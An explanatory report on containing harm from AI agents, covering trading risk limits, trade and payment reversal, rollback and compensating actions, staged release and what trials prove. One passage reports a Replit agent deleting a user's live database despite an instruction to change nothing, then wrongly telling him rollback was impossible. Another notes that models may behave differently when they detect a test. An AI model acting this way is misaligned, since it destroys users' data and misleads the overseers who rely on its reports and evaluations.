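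In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the on-off setting that had activated the old feature. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Because Power Peg no longer had its counter, the server kept sending small orders for customers whose orders it had already filled.

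The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too.

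Knight had limits, but nothing connected them to the router. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit. The main monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

Knight built up its positions at an average rate of about $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second. The firm eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000. Knight could have set that limit without knowing about Power Peg. The SEC had estimated that the nearly 1,400 brokers covered by its rule would together spend about $114 million setting up their controls. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC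 (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A mistaken order got past many working limits at Citigroup's London trading business. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. Because its price data was missing, the software had used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

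A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all together. The order then shrank in stages:

| What happened | Number of share orders | Value |
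|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected some for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended some during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The selling program spread its orders over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. The limits and the slow schedule together kept 99.7% of the basket off the market. Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader intended, and it lost $48 million. A broad European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

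The main hard block applied a $2 billion limit to each share separately, so a basket of 349 shares worth up to $698 billion could have passed without breaching it. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on whole baskets from 2013, but London had none, and the FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. The PRA added that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had never tested the path of an order through all of them.

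Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing more, and then left it there for two years. Limits easily become too loose this way, because people complain when a tight limit blocks real business but don't notice a loose one until there is an accident. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, expects firms to return temporary thresholds to their earlier values (*Market Access Rule*).

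### Many small limits and one large total

Knight and Citigroup each made a mistake that a limit on that firm alone could have contained. In the flash crash of 2010, by contrast, the fast traders already kept their holdings small, and a stricter limit on their positions might have made them sell sooner.

A cap on each participant does guarantee a maximum for the group, but a very high one. Suppose each of 1,000 agents either buys or sells $10,000 of a share, with equal probability. If they all do the same thing, the net flow (purchases minus sales) is $10 million in one direction. How large it typically is depends on the correlation between agents, which is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always agree. For N agents that each trade an amount c, with correlation ρ between any two, the typical net flow, measured by its standard deviation, is

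c·√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

Independent agents produce about $316,000, because most purchases and sales cancel out. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure is about $7.1 million, or 22 times as much, although no agent has exceeded its limit. The last column of the table spreads the same money over ten times as many agents:

| Correlation | 1,000 agents trading $10,000 each | 10,000 agents trading $1,000 each |
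|---|---|---|
| 0 | $316,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.01 | $1.05 million | $1.00 million |
| 0.1 | $3.18 million | $3.16 million |
| 0.5 | $7.07 million | $7.07 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the flow, and it would be very hard to detect by comparing two agents' records. Giving smaller limits to more agents helps only if the agents are almost independent.

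To bring the typical flow back to $316,000, a rule-maker would have to cut each of the 1,000 agents' caps to about $3,000 if the correlation were 0.01, and to about $450 if it were 0.5. To guarantee that limit without knowing the correlation, the rule-maker would have to cut them to $316. Limits can therefore work without a forecast, but only if they are strict enough to block a great deal of harmless trade. A marketplace could instead cap total sales and refuse any beyond the cap, but agents that saw the cap approaching would then have a reason to sell first, as investors do before a market-wide halt.

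### Do AI agents act alike?

Many AI agents depend on the same few models (often called monoculture), so they could be highly correlated. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that could be explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remainders agreed. The more capable two models were, the more their remainders agreed. Whether the same company had built both models made no clear difference, so using several suppliers may not reduce the correlation much.

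The part the models shared was about half the variance of a single model's remainder, which implies a correlation near 0.5. This figure is uncertain because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent evidence. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model, which removes some of the random variation that would make individual trades differ.

Acting alike can be useful when the agents are right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, language-model traders kept the price closer to the share's true value than random traders did, and the price became more accurate as they made up more of the market. But when every agent read the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high, the result reversed, and pricing errors were five to seven times as large with only language-model traders as with only random ones.

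Limits can themselves make agents act alike. The simulated agents started with equal amounts of cash and shares, so they reached their limits at about the same time and then reacted in similar ways, whichever model they used. A rule-maker who gives every agent the same budget may cause some of the similar behavior that makes budgets less effective. Varying the budgets would make agents reach their limits at more varied times.

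An experiment at the US Federal Reserve seems to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat a study in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset after receiving a private hint about its value and seeing earlier trades. The models based their decisions on their own hints 61–97% of the time, depending on the set-up, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They disregarded their hints because of others' trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the crowd.

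The two findings are compatible. Herding, as Hansen and Lee define it, means ignoring one's own information to follow the market. Agents that follow their own hints will behave differently if the hints differ, but a thousand of them will all sell if they receive the same bad hint. One of Hansen and Lee's variations bears on monoculture, though they did not set out to study it. When they used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions. A shared quirk like this could push many agents the same way even if none of them watched the others.

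### Budgets and permissions for agents

Limits on AI agents must be enforced outside the model for the same reason Knight needed a check outside its router. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined seven AI trading systems with public code and found that none enforces a position limit or a loss limit outside the language model. None of them sends orders to a broker either, so whoever connects one to a real market must add the limits or rely on the broker's. The model may be too slow to act as a safeguard, since one widely used system takes more than four minutes to decide.

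In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a 9.2% crash to 17.3%. The extra fall disappeared when software outside the model froze orders automatically or enforced hard loss limits.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such limits with real money. They gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Software outside the models blocked any trade that would put more than 15% of an account into one market or spend more than the account held. The models could not borrow or move money between accounts. The software also blocked them from using anything except a trading tool, web search and a notebook.

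Over 57 days the models lost between 16% and 31% of their money. Each could lose at most $10,000, and nobody had to predict how badly it would trade to know that. The 15% cap still left a gap like the one in Citigroup's controls, because seven bets of nearly 15% can use up an account, and all seven may depend on the same event. The agents also traded amounts too small to move prices, so the test cannot show what a large population would do within the same limits.

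Payment schemes apply a similar idea to shopping. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy and on what conditions. The agent cannot rewrite the mandate, but a badly drafted one offers little protection. An agent allowed to spend up to $50 per purchase, with no daily limit, could spend $72,000 in a day by buying something every minute.

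### When the harm is not money

Some limits in the trading rules already count something other than money. The European throttle counts repeated executions, and another European cap counts messages. A company could similarly limit a customer-service agent to opening 50 customer files a day, if the job requires no more. That limit would prevent the agent from opening 5,000, whether because of a programming error, a misunderstanding or a criminal's instructions.

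Counts like this are cruder than a dollar limit because harms to privacy don't add up as neatly as financial losses. One file containing the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner may matter more than a thousand shopping lists, and several facts that are harmless separately may identify a person when combined.

An agent's access can be limited even when nobody can measure the harm it could cause. If an agent can open only the file of the customer it is serving and keeps nothing afterwards, a leak exposes one customer at a time, however sensitive the file is.

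Permissions can combine in ways that the people who grant them don't expect. For example, one agent may be able to read customer files but not send email, while another can send email but not read the files. If the two can exchange messages, they can leak a file together while each stays within its own permissions. A cautious company would treat all agents that can communicate as a single agent, and limit their combined permissions. This is practical for a dozen agents with one owner, but the combined permissions of thousands of agents with different owners would cover almost everything.

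## Which actions can be undone afterwards?

Limits reduce the damage from a mistaken order but cannot reverse the part that gets through. When Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake in 2022, the sales stood and the firm bore the loss. But an exchange can sometimes cancel a trade, and a bank can sometimes return a payment. Reversal suits unpredictable systems because whoever decides on it can already see what went wrong.

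### How exchanges cancel trades

An exchange may cancel a trade that it judges "clearly erroneous". Under the American rules in force in May 2010, it compared the price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale on any exchange. According to the SEC (2009), it could consider cancelling the trade only if the two differed by more than 10% for shares under $25, 5% for shares between $25 and $50, and 3% for shares above $50. It generally had to start its review within 30 minutes of the trade and finish within another 30. The test depends on the price and not on the trader's intentions, so someone who types the wrong quantity but sells at a normal price has no claim.

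The crash of 6 May 2010 produced absurd prices in hundreds of securities at once. The SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that officials from the exchanges agreed on a common threshold for cancelling trades only after the market had closed. They cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% or more away from the last trade before that period. For ordinary errors in one or a few stocks, exchanges had typically used a threshold of 10–20%. The cancelled trades were in 326 securities, 227 of them exchange-traded funds.

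The 60% cutoff meant that sales at nearly the same price could have very different outcomes. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15.90 and the seller got the shares back, but they let a sale at $16.10 stand, which left that seller $23.90 a share worse off once the price recovered.

Many sellers did not qualify to have their trades cancelled. In exchange-traded funds alone, about 21,700 trades at 10–60% below the 2:40 price stood. The sellers received about $219 million, which by a rough calculation was $64 million less than their holdings had been worth at 2:40, though part of that gap reflects the fall in the whole market. Financial Advisor's *Herds and Bubbles* describes one such seller, Gary Pinder, who had left a stop order on a Vanguard fund and took a substantial loss.

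Some buyers lost money because of the cancellations. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 of the $40 shares at $15.90 and resold them a minute later at $30. The exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the resale, so the firm had sold 1,000 shares it did not own. If it had to buy them at $39.50, it lost $9,500. If both trades had stood, it would have made $14,100.

### Why buyers need to know the rule

A firm that fears this outcome may stop buying in a crash. Let p be the price it pays, s the price at which it resells, and v the price after the recovery. It gains s − p if the purchase stands and loses v − s if the exchange cancels it. If q is the chance of cancellation, buying is worthwhile only when

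(1 − q)(s − p) > q(v − s), which simplifies to q < (s − p)/(v − p).

If a firm resells at $30 and the price then recovers to $40, the firm can tolerate any chance of cancellation below 50% if it paid $20, but only about 1% if it paid $29.90, for a profit of ten cents. Fast traders rely on small profits like this, so a slight doubt about the rule could drive them away.

Some evidence suggests that such doubts mattered in 2010. Many of the firms that regulators interviewed objected to the 60% threshold and to the opaque way the exchanges had applied it, according to the findings reprinted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010). The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, similarly concluded in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that uncertain traders withdraw or sell, and that unclear cancellation rules make this worse.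 But interviews cannot show how many firms left for this reason and how many left because prices were plunging or their data was late.

The SEC (2010) approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades in September of that year. When an event affects more than 20 stocks, exchanges cancel trades priced at least 30% away from the reference price. For events affecting five to 20 stocks, the threshold is 10%. A firm that buys a share with a $40 reference price for $28.01 during a crash affecting more than 20 stocks therefore knows the purchase will stand.

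The new rule was tested in August 2012, when Knight Capital's faulty router flooded the market with orders. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks affected, and Schapiro declined to let them cancel more. Further cancellations would have helped Knight at the expense of firms that had traded with it in good faith, and would have given other brokers less reason to test their routers.

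Price bands have since made cancellation less important, because they stop most such trades from happening.

### Getting a payment back

Finality is the point after which a trade or payment can no longer be cancelled under the rules. Payments reach it at very different times:

| Payment | Who can get the money back | Time to complain | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | A customer who did not make the purchase, or did not receive what the merchant promised | Often 120 days | The merchant |
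| US electronic transfer from a consumer's account | A customer whose account someone else used without authority | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | The bank, apart from the first $50, or $500 if the customer is slow to report a lost card |
| British bank transfer | A customer whom a fraudster tricked into paying | 13 months | The sending and receiving banks, half each, up to £85,000 |
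| US wire transfer | Generally no one, unless the recipient agrees or a court orders it | No fixed period | The sender |

A chargeback reverses a credit card payment. The customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback, for example with proof of delivery. If the merchant has gone out of business, its bank usually has to pay.

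Britain's rule, in force since October 2024, instead makes the banks repay the victim out of their own money, because the fraudster may have emptied the receiving account within minutes. The payment remains final. Having to repay victims gives both banks a reason to look for fraud, including the one that opened the fraudster's account.

Wire transfers can be hard to undo when no arrangement exists for reversing them. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $8 million in interest but sent them nearly $900 million. Some lenders returned the money, while others kept about $500 million. A court ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2022. Correcting the mistake took two years, although the bank knew exactly where the money had gone.

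These rules assume that a person makes the payment. American law does not treat a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave account access to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI agents, a customer whose agent buys the wrong thing may have no claim against the bank. It is also unclear whether Britain's rule would help when a fraudster deceives only the payer's agent. In *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's Breeden (2026) lists disputes and liability over such payments among the main issues that regulators have yet to settle.

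### Two thefts on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers, and no company can cancel an entry in it. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in the program to move 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. But the program made anyone who withdrew money in this way wait about four weeks before spending it.

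Ethereum's developers used those weeks to write new ledger software that moved the fund's ether to an account from which investors could claim refunds. Most operators of the ledger adopted it on 20 July. A minority objected to rewriting the ledger for anyone's benefit and kept running the old version under the name Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Some people called for another reversal, but Ethereum's developers rejected the idea. Tim Beiko, who coordinates their work, explained that the DAO's ether had been stuck in one place, whereas Bybit's thieves could move theirs immediately.

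Restoring the whole ledger to its state before the theft would also have reversed everyone else's transactions since then, but not what people had done outside the ledger in exchange. Someone who had sold ether for dollars would have got the ether back and kept the dollars. Bybit covered its customers' losses itself. The issuer of one token recovered part of what was stolen, about $43 million, because withdrawals took several hours to clear.

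Reversal therefore needs a record of who held what, an authority whose decision others accept, and someone to absorb the loss. It also needs a time limit, or nobody could safely spend what they receive. A good record alone is not enough. Ethereum's was excellent in both cases, but in 2016 most operators accepted the change while the money was still stuck, whereas in 2025 the ether had been moved before anyone could have organized a vote.

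### Rollback and compensating actions

Databases routinely undo unfinished work. Moving $100 between two accounts requires two changes, one to each balance. The database treats them as a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, and saves the old balances in a log. If the computer fails after the first change, the database uses the log to restore the old balance, which is called rollback. This works because the database locks both balances until the transaction is complete, so nobody else can act on a half-finished transfer.

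A company can't lock its records for days while somebody arranges a trip. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem (1987) proposed an alternative in *Sagas*. They split a long task into short transactions T1, T2 and so on, and pair each with a compensating action, a second action that offsets the effects of the first. If the task fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse:

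T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, but cannot find a rental car. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. If the airline charges $50 for cancelling, the customer ends up $50 poorer. Another traveler may meanwhile have found the flight full and paid more for a different one, and the agent's compensating actions will not reverse that loss.

Compensating actions can also fail. If ten actions each have an independent 99% chance of success, all ten will succeed about 90% of the time. At 95% each, that drops to about 60%. Software can retry a failed action, but it has to detect which actions have already worked, or it may send the same refund twice.

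Neither method can undo effects outside the participating systems. A log can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email that a customer has read or recover cash that a machine has dispensed. Software engineers therefore often delay external actions until every earlier step has succeeded. For example, a travel agent's program could wait to email the itinerary until all the bookings are confirmed.

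### Undo for AI agents

Researchers have begun to build these methods into the software around AI agents. *STRATUS* (2025), from the University of Illinois and IBM, uses agents to repair faults in cloud computing services. The software allows only changes it can undo. If a repair leaves the service worse than before, the software reverses it and the agents try another. STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many test problems as earlier systems, but the comparison was between whole systems, so the ability to undo changes may explain only part of the improvement.

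*Atomix* (Mohammadi et al., 2026) presents software for agents that use outside tools. The software delays the effects it can hold back until it is safe to proceed, and tracks the others so that it can compensate for them if the task fails. Someone still has to write a compensating action for each tool, and for some tools there isn't one.

Whether a deletion can be undone can depend on backups. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and it worked. Replit then announced that it would keep test databases separate from live ones.

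The agent was wrong about both the deletion and the recovery, so an owner shouldn't rely on an agent to judge whether its own actions are reversible. The owner also has to keep the backup where the agent cannot delete it. The failure rate of such recoveries is unknown. Reid and colleagues point out that data on agent failures is scarce and that companies mostly don't disclose the less dramatic ones.

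### A spending limit that arrives too late

Lemkin could restore his own database without asking anyone, but an owner can't withdraw a commitment their agent has made to another company without outside help. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. The owner has to rely on the other company's cooperation, a dispute process in the contract, or the law, all of which work at human speed.

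They illustrate this with a company whose agent is buying server hardware in an online marketplace. The company authorizes the agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. During that time, a manager realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can then only turn to the marketplace's dispute process.

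Suppose the price is $18,000. If the agent had checked its limit again just before signing, it would have found that it could spend only $10,000 and stopped. A clearance period, a wait between the agreement and the point at which it becomes binding, would also help if the manager noticed the mistake after signing. The table compares the options, assuming that the marketplace checks the buyer's limit again at the end of a 24-hour clearance period:

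| When the manager cuts the limit | One check at the start | Another check at signing | 24-hour clearance period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day before signing | The deal stands | The agent does not sign | The marketplace cancels the deal |
| Six hours after signing | The deal stands | The deal stands | The marketplace cancels the deal |
| Two days after signing | The deal stands | The deal stands | The deal stands |

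The second check adds almost no burden. The clearance period covers more cases but makes every buyer wait, and it works only if the seller does not ship the hardware or order parts in the meantime. It also achieves little unless a person or program reviews the deal before the period ends. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents should issue a structured statement of the terms before committing, which the reviewer could compare with the company's instructions.

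Buyers could also abuse a free right to cancel by signing, looking for a better price, and cancelling if they find one. If the price of such hardware typically moves 1% in a day, and changes follow a normal distribution, this right is worth about 0.4% of the purchase, or $72. Sellers would add that to their prices. After a sudden fall in prices, thousands of buyers' agents might cancel together, and the safeguard would spread the shock to every seller. A marketplace could prevent most of this by charging for cancellations or allowing them only for specified errors, such as an out-of-date limit.

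Clearance periods also add up along a supply chain. If five companies each wait for the previous deal to clear before placing their own orders, a 24-hour period becomes five days. If they don't wait, one cancellation may force four others.

### Sorting actions before an agent takes them

Agents' actions fall into three groups, according to what can be done about them afterwards:

| Kind of action | What the owner can do afterwards | Examples |
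|---|---|---|
| Erasable | Restore the earlier state | Editing a file that has a saved version; making a payment that has not cleared |
| Compensable | Offset the effect, at some cost | Buying goods that the seller will take back; buying shares, which the owner can sell at the current price |
| Irreversible | Apologize, pay damages or limit further harm | Sending a customer's medical history to another company; deleting the only copy of a photograph |

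An action can move from one group to another. An email is erasable while it waits in the outbox but irreversible once someone has read it. A share purchase is cheap to offset in a calm market but expensive in a crash, when many other owners may also be trying to sell.

Disclosures of data also differ in how far they can be undone. A leaked password is compensable, because the company can replace it, provided the company notices the leak before a thief does. Nobody can replace a leaked medical history, and even if the recipient deletes the file, the sender cannot check that no copy remains or that nobody has read it.

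An owner can use this sorting to decide which actions people should review. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 50 are irreversible, and each review takes two minutes. Reviewing every action would take 333 hours a day, whereas reviewing only the irreversible ones would take less than two. The agents could take erasable actions freely, and compensable ones up to a total the company could offset.

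It can be difficult to decide which group an action belongs to. A delete command can be undone only if the folder has backups. The owner has to know what a tool can affect and who else will receive the result, but does not have to foresee what an agent will do with the tool. A cautious owner would treat any unfamiliar tool's actions as irreversible until someone had tested its undo function.

Careful design can also reduce the number of irreversible actions. Reid and colleagues describe agents that never handle real personal data. The agent writes its messages with placeholders, such as a customer number, and separate software fills in the real values only for recipients authorized to see them. If the agent sends a message to the wrong company, that company receives a placeholder and can't identify the person without the table that links the two.

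## What can sandboxes and staged release show before full use?

An owner who doesn't know what a tool will do can first try it on a copy of the data. This is a simple technical sandbox, a restricted setting where a system runs with limited access to the outside world. Staged release instead tests a system in the real world, giving it more users or powers in steps, with each step depending on how the last one went. Both methods rely on a small sample of experience rather than a forecast, so their value depends on how closely that sample resembles full use.

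### Releasing software in steps

Software companies routinely release new versions in stages, and Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the procedure. Engineers send a small share of users' requests to the new version, called the canary, and the rest to the old version, the control. They compare the two on a few measures, such as how often requests fail and how long replies take. If the canary does much worse, they withdraw it. Otherwise, they send it more requests.

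If a new version fails on 20% of the requests it receives, but receives only 5% of all requests, it causes 1% of all requests to fail until engineers find the problem. They have to look at each version's figures separately, because a 1% failure rate is easy to miss in the total.

A small canary can miss rare faults. If a service handles a million requests an hour, a canary that receives 5% of them gets 50,000. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 then has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first hour, although a full release would produce about ten failures an hour. Engineers can run the canary longer or make it larger, but a larger canary exposes more users to any fault. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate from Waze, a navigation company, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. If that estimate is right, the other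 three quarters need some other remedy.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for attacks. It released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the small, frequent updates that added new attack techniques for the program to look for.

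One of those updates went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

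The underlying fault was months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of check expected 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. Any update that examined the 21st piece would make the program read past the end of its data and crash. The company's tests and four earlier updates had all used a wildcard there, a setting that accepts anything, so none of them examined the 21st piece. The four updates ran on customers' machines without trouble, which increased CrowdStrike's confidence but provided no evidence about the faulty part.

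A canary release would almost certainly have caught this fault, since a crashed computer is easy to detect. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Withdrawing the update could not fix machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

CrowdStrike now sends these updates to successively larger groups of machines and checks the results before each step. This delays updates that are meant to counter new attacks quickly, and the last machines to receive them stay exposed to those attacks the longest.

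### Driverless taxis on freeways

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, took its cars onto freeways in stages. In January 2024, it announced driverless freeway trips around Phoenix for its own employees (Waymo, 2024). After more than a year of trips with employees and their guests, it offered freeway trips to some paying riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). It later added freeway trips in Miami and Austin.

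In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and gradually brought the rides back from late July.

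The problem returned on 5 November, when three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five markets, including those outside California.

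Staging limited the damage. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it could withdraw from freeways while still providing more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Staging was less successful at finding faults in advance. The incidents in the recall report began five months after Waymo started carrying paying riders, and more than two years after the first employee trips. Construction closures are uncommon and varied, so even a long trial may include few of them. The problem's return in November also shows that repairs need their own trials.

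Waymo's general safety record is good. Over 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, the company counted 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). But averages over so many miles are weak evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes. Bryan Reimer, an automated-vehicle researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so a car today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

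### What a trial without failures proves

Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 trial runs without a failure. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a perfect record is

(1 − p)^1000.

This equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. An agent that fails three times in every thousand runs would therefore still pass the trial one time in twenty. In general, n runs without failure leave room for a failure rate of about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to an agent that will later carry out ten million runs:

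| Trial runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in ten million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Up to 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Up to 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | Up to 30 |

To be equally confident that the agent fails no more than once in ten million runs, the owner would need 30 million trial runs without a failure, three times the planned use. A trial can therefore rule out common failures but not rare ones. If a rare failure would be catastrophic, the owner needs other protection, such as a limit on what the agent can do.

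The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. The seven Waymo cars that drove into the same closure on 18 May all made the same mistake. If 1,000 runs consist of 100 situations repeated ten times each, and every repeat gives the same result, they provide only as much evidence as 100 runs, and the plausible failure rate rises to 3%. The trial must also resemble later use, which is doubtful for AI models that behave differently when they detect a test.

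### Why interaction weakens the inference

Trials of single agents cannot reveal failures that arise only between agents, a problem that Reid and colleagues call the single-agent evaluation gap. Testing agents together helps, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of agents. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. A trial with 100 of the 10,000 agents, or 1%, therefore covers only about 0.01% of the pairs. The number of groups of three grows even faster, from 161,700 to about 167 billion.

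If the 10,000 agents are copies of ten designs, a company could test all 55 pairs of designs, including each design paired with itself. But some effects depend on how many agents there are and how densely they are connected.

Suppose that any two agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being connected, and that an error in one agent spreads to every agent connected to it, then on to their connections, and so on:

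| Agents | Average connections per agent | Agents that one error reaches, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | About 1 on average |
| 500 | 0.5 | About 2 on average |
| 800 | 0.8 | About 5 on average |
| 2,000 | 2 | About 1,600 in four cases out of five, otherwise very few |
| 10,000 | 10 | Nearly all |

Above a critical point of one connection per agent on average, reached here at about 1,000 agents, an error can spread through most of the population instead of dying out. A trial with 100 agents would never show this, even if it were repeated a thousand times. An operator who expands from 500 agents to 800 gets some warning because errors reach further, but one who jumps from 500 to 2,000 gets almost none. Measuring how far each error travels is therefore worthwhile at every stage, even if all the errors so far have been harmless.

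The number of agents can also be a poor measure of risk. If each agent keeps dealing with the same few partners, a larger population may be no more dangerous. But a new directory that helped agents find one another could push a population past the critical point even if its size stayed the same.

Interaction can also spoil the comparison between a canary and its control. Google warns that a bad canary may also harm the control when the two share equipment. Agents in the same market share stock and customers. Say 1,000 people each have an agent trying to buy one of 100 concert tickets, so each person has a 10% chance. A company gives 50 of them a faster version, and all 50 get tickets. The other 950 compete for the remaining 50 tickets, and their chance falls to about 5%. The trial makes the faster version look very successful, but once everyone has it, everyone's chance is 10% again, and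 the ticket website has to handle 1,000 faster agents. The company could avoid this mistake by running the old version in one market and the new version in another, provided the two markets are similar and don't affect each other.

### Simulated markets and sandbox economies

Researchers can push a simulation past a critical point without hurting anyone. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is building a simulated financial market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents built on language models manage investment portfolios in this market alongside programs that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, and plan to examine whether the agents make market stress worse. The project was still under way in June 2026.

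Such a simulation could run the same crash a thousand times with different mixes of agents, which no real market can do. But its results are only as good as the rules someone writes for how prices respond to trades. A simulation is more useful for discovering that a dangerous loop is possible than for estimating how often it will occur.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose sandbox economies, which fall between a simulation and the ordinary economy. A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It can be designed or arise by accident, and the more it and the outside economy affect each other, the more permeable it is. The researchers expect the current course to produce a vast, permeable agent economy by accident. "Sandbox" is a loose term for such an economy, since, as they acknowledge,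 a fully permeable one would amount to agents simply taking part in the human economy.

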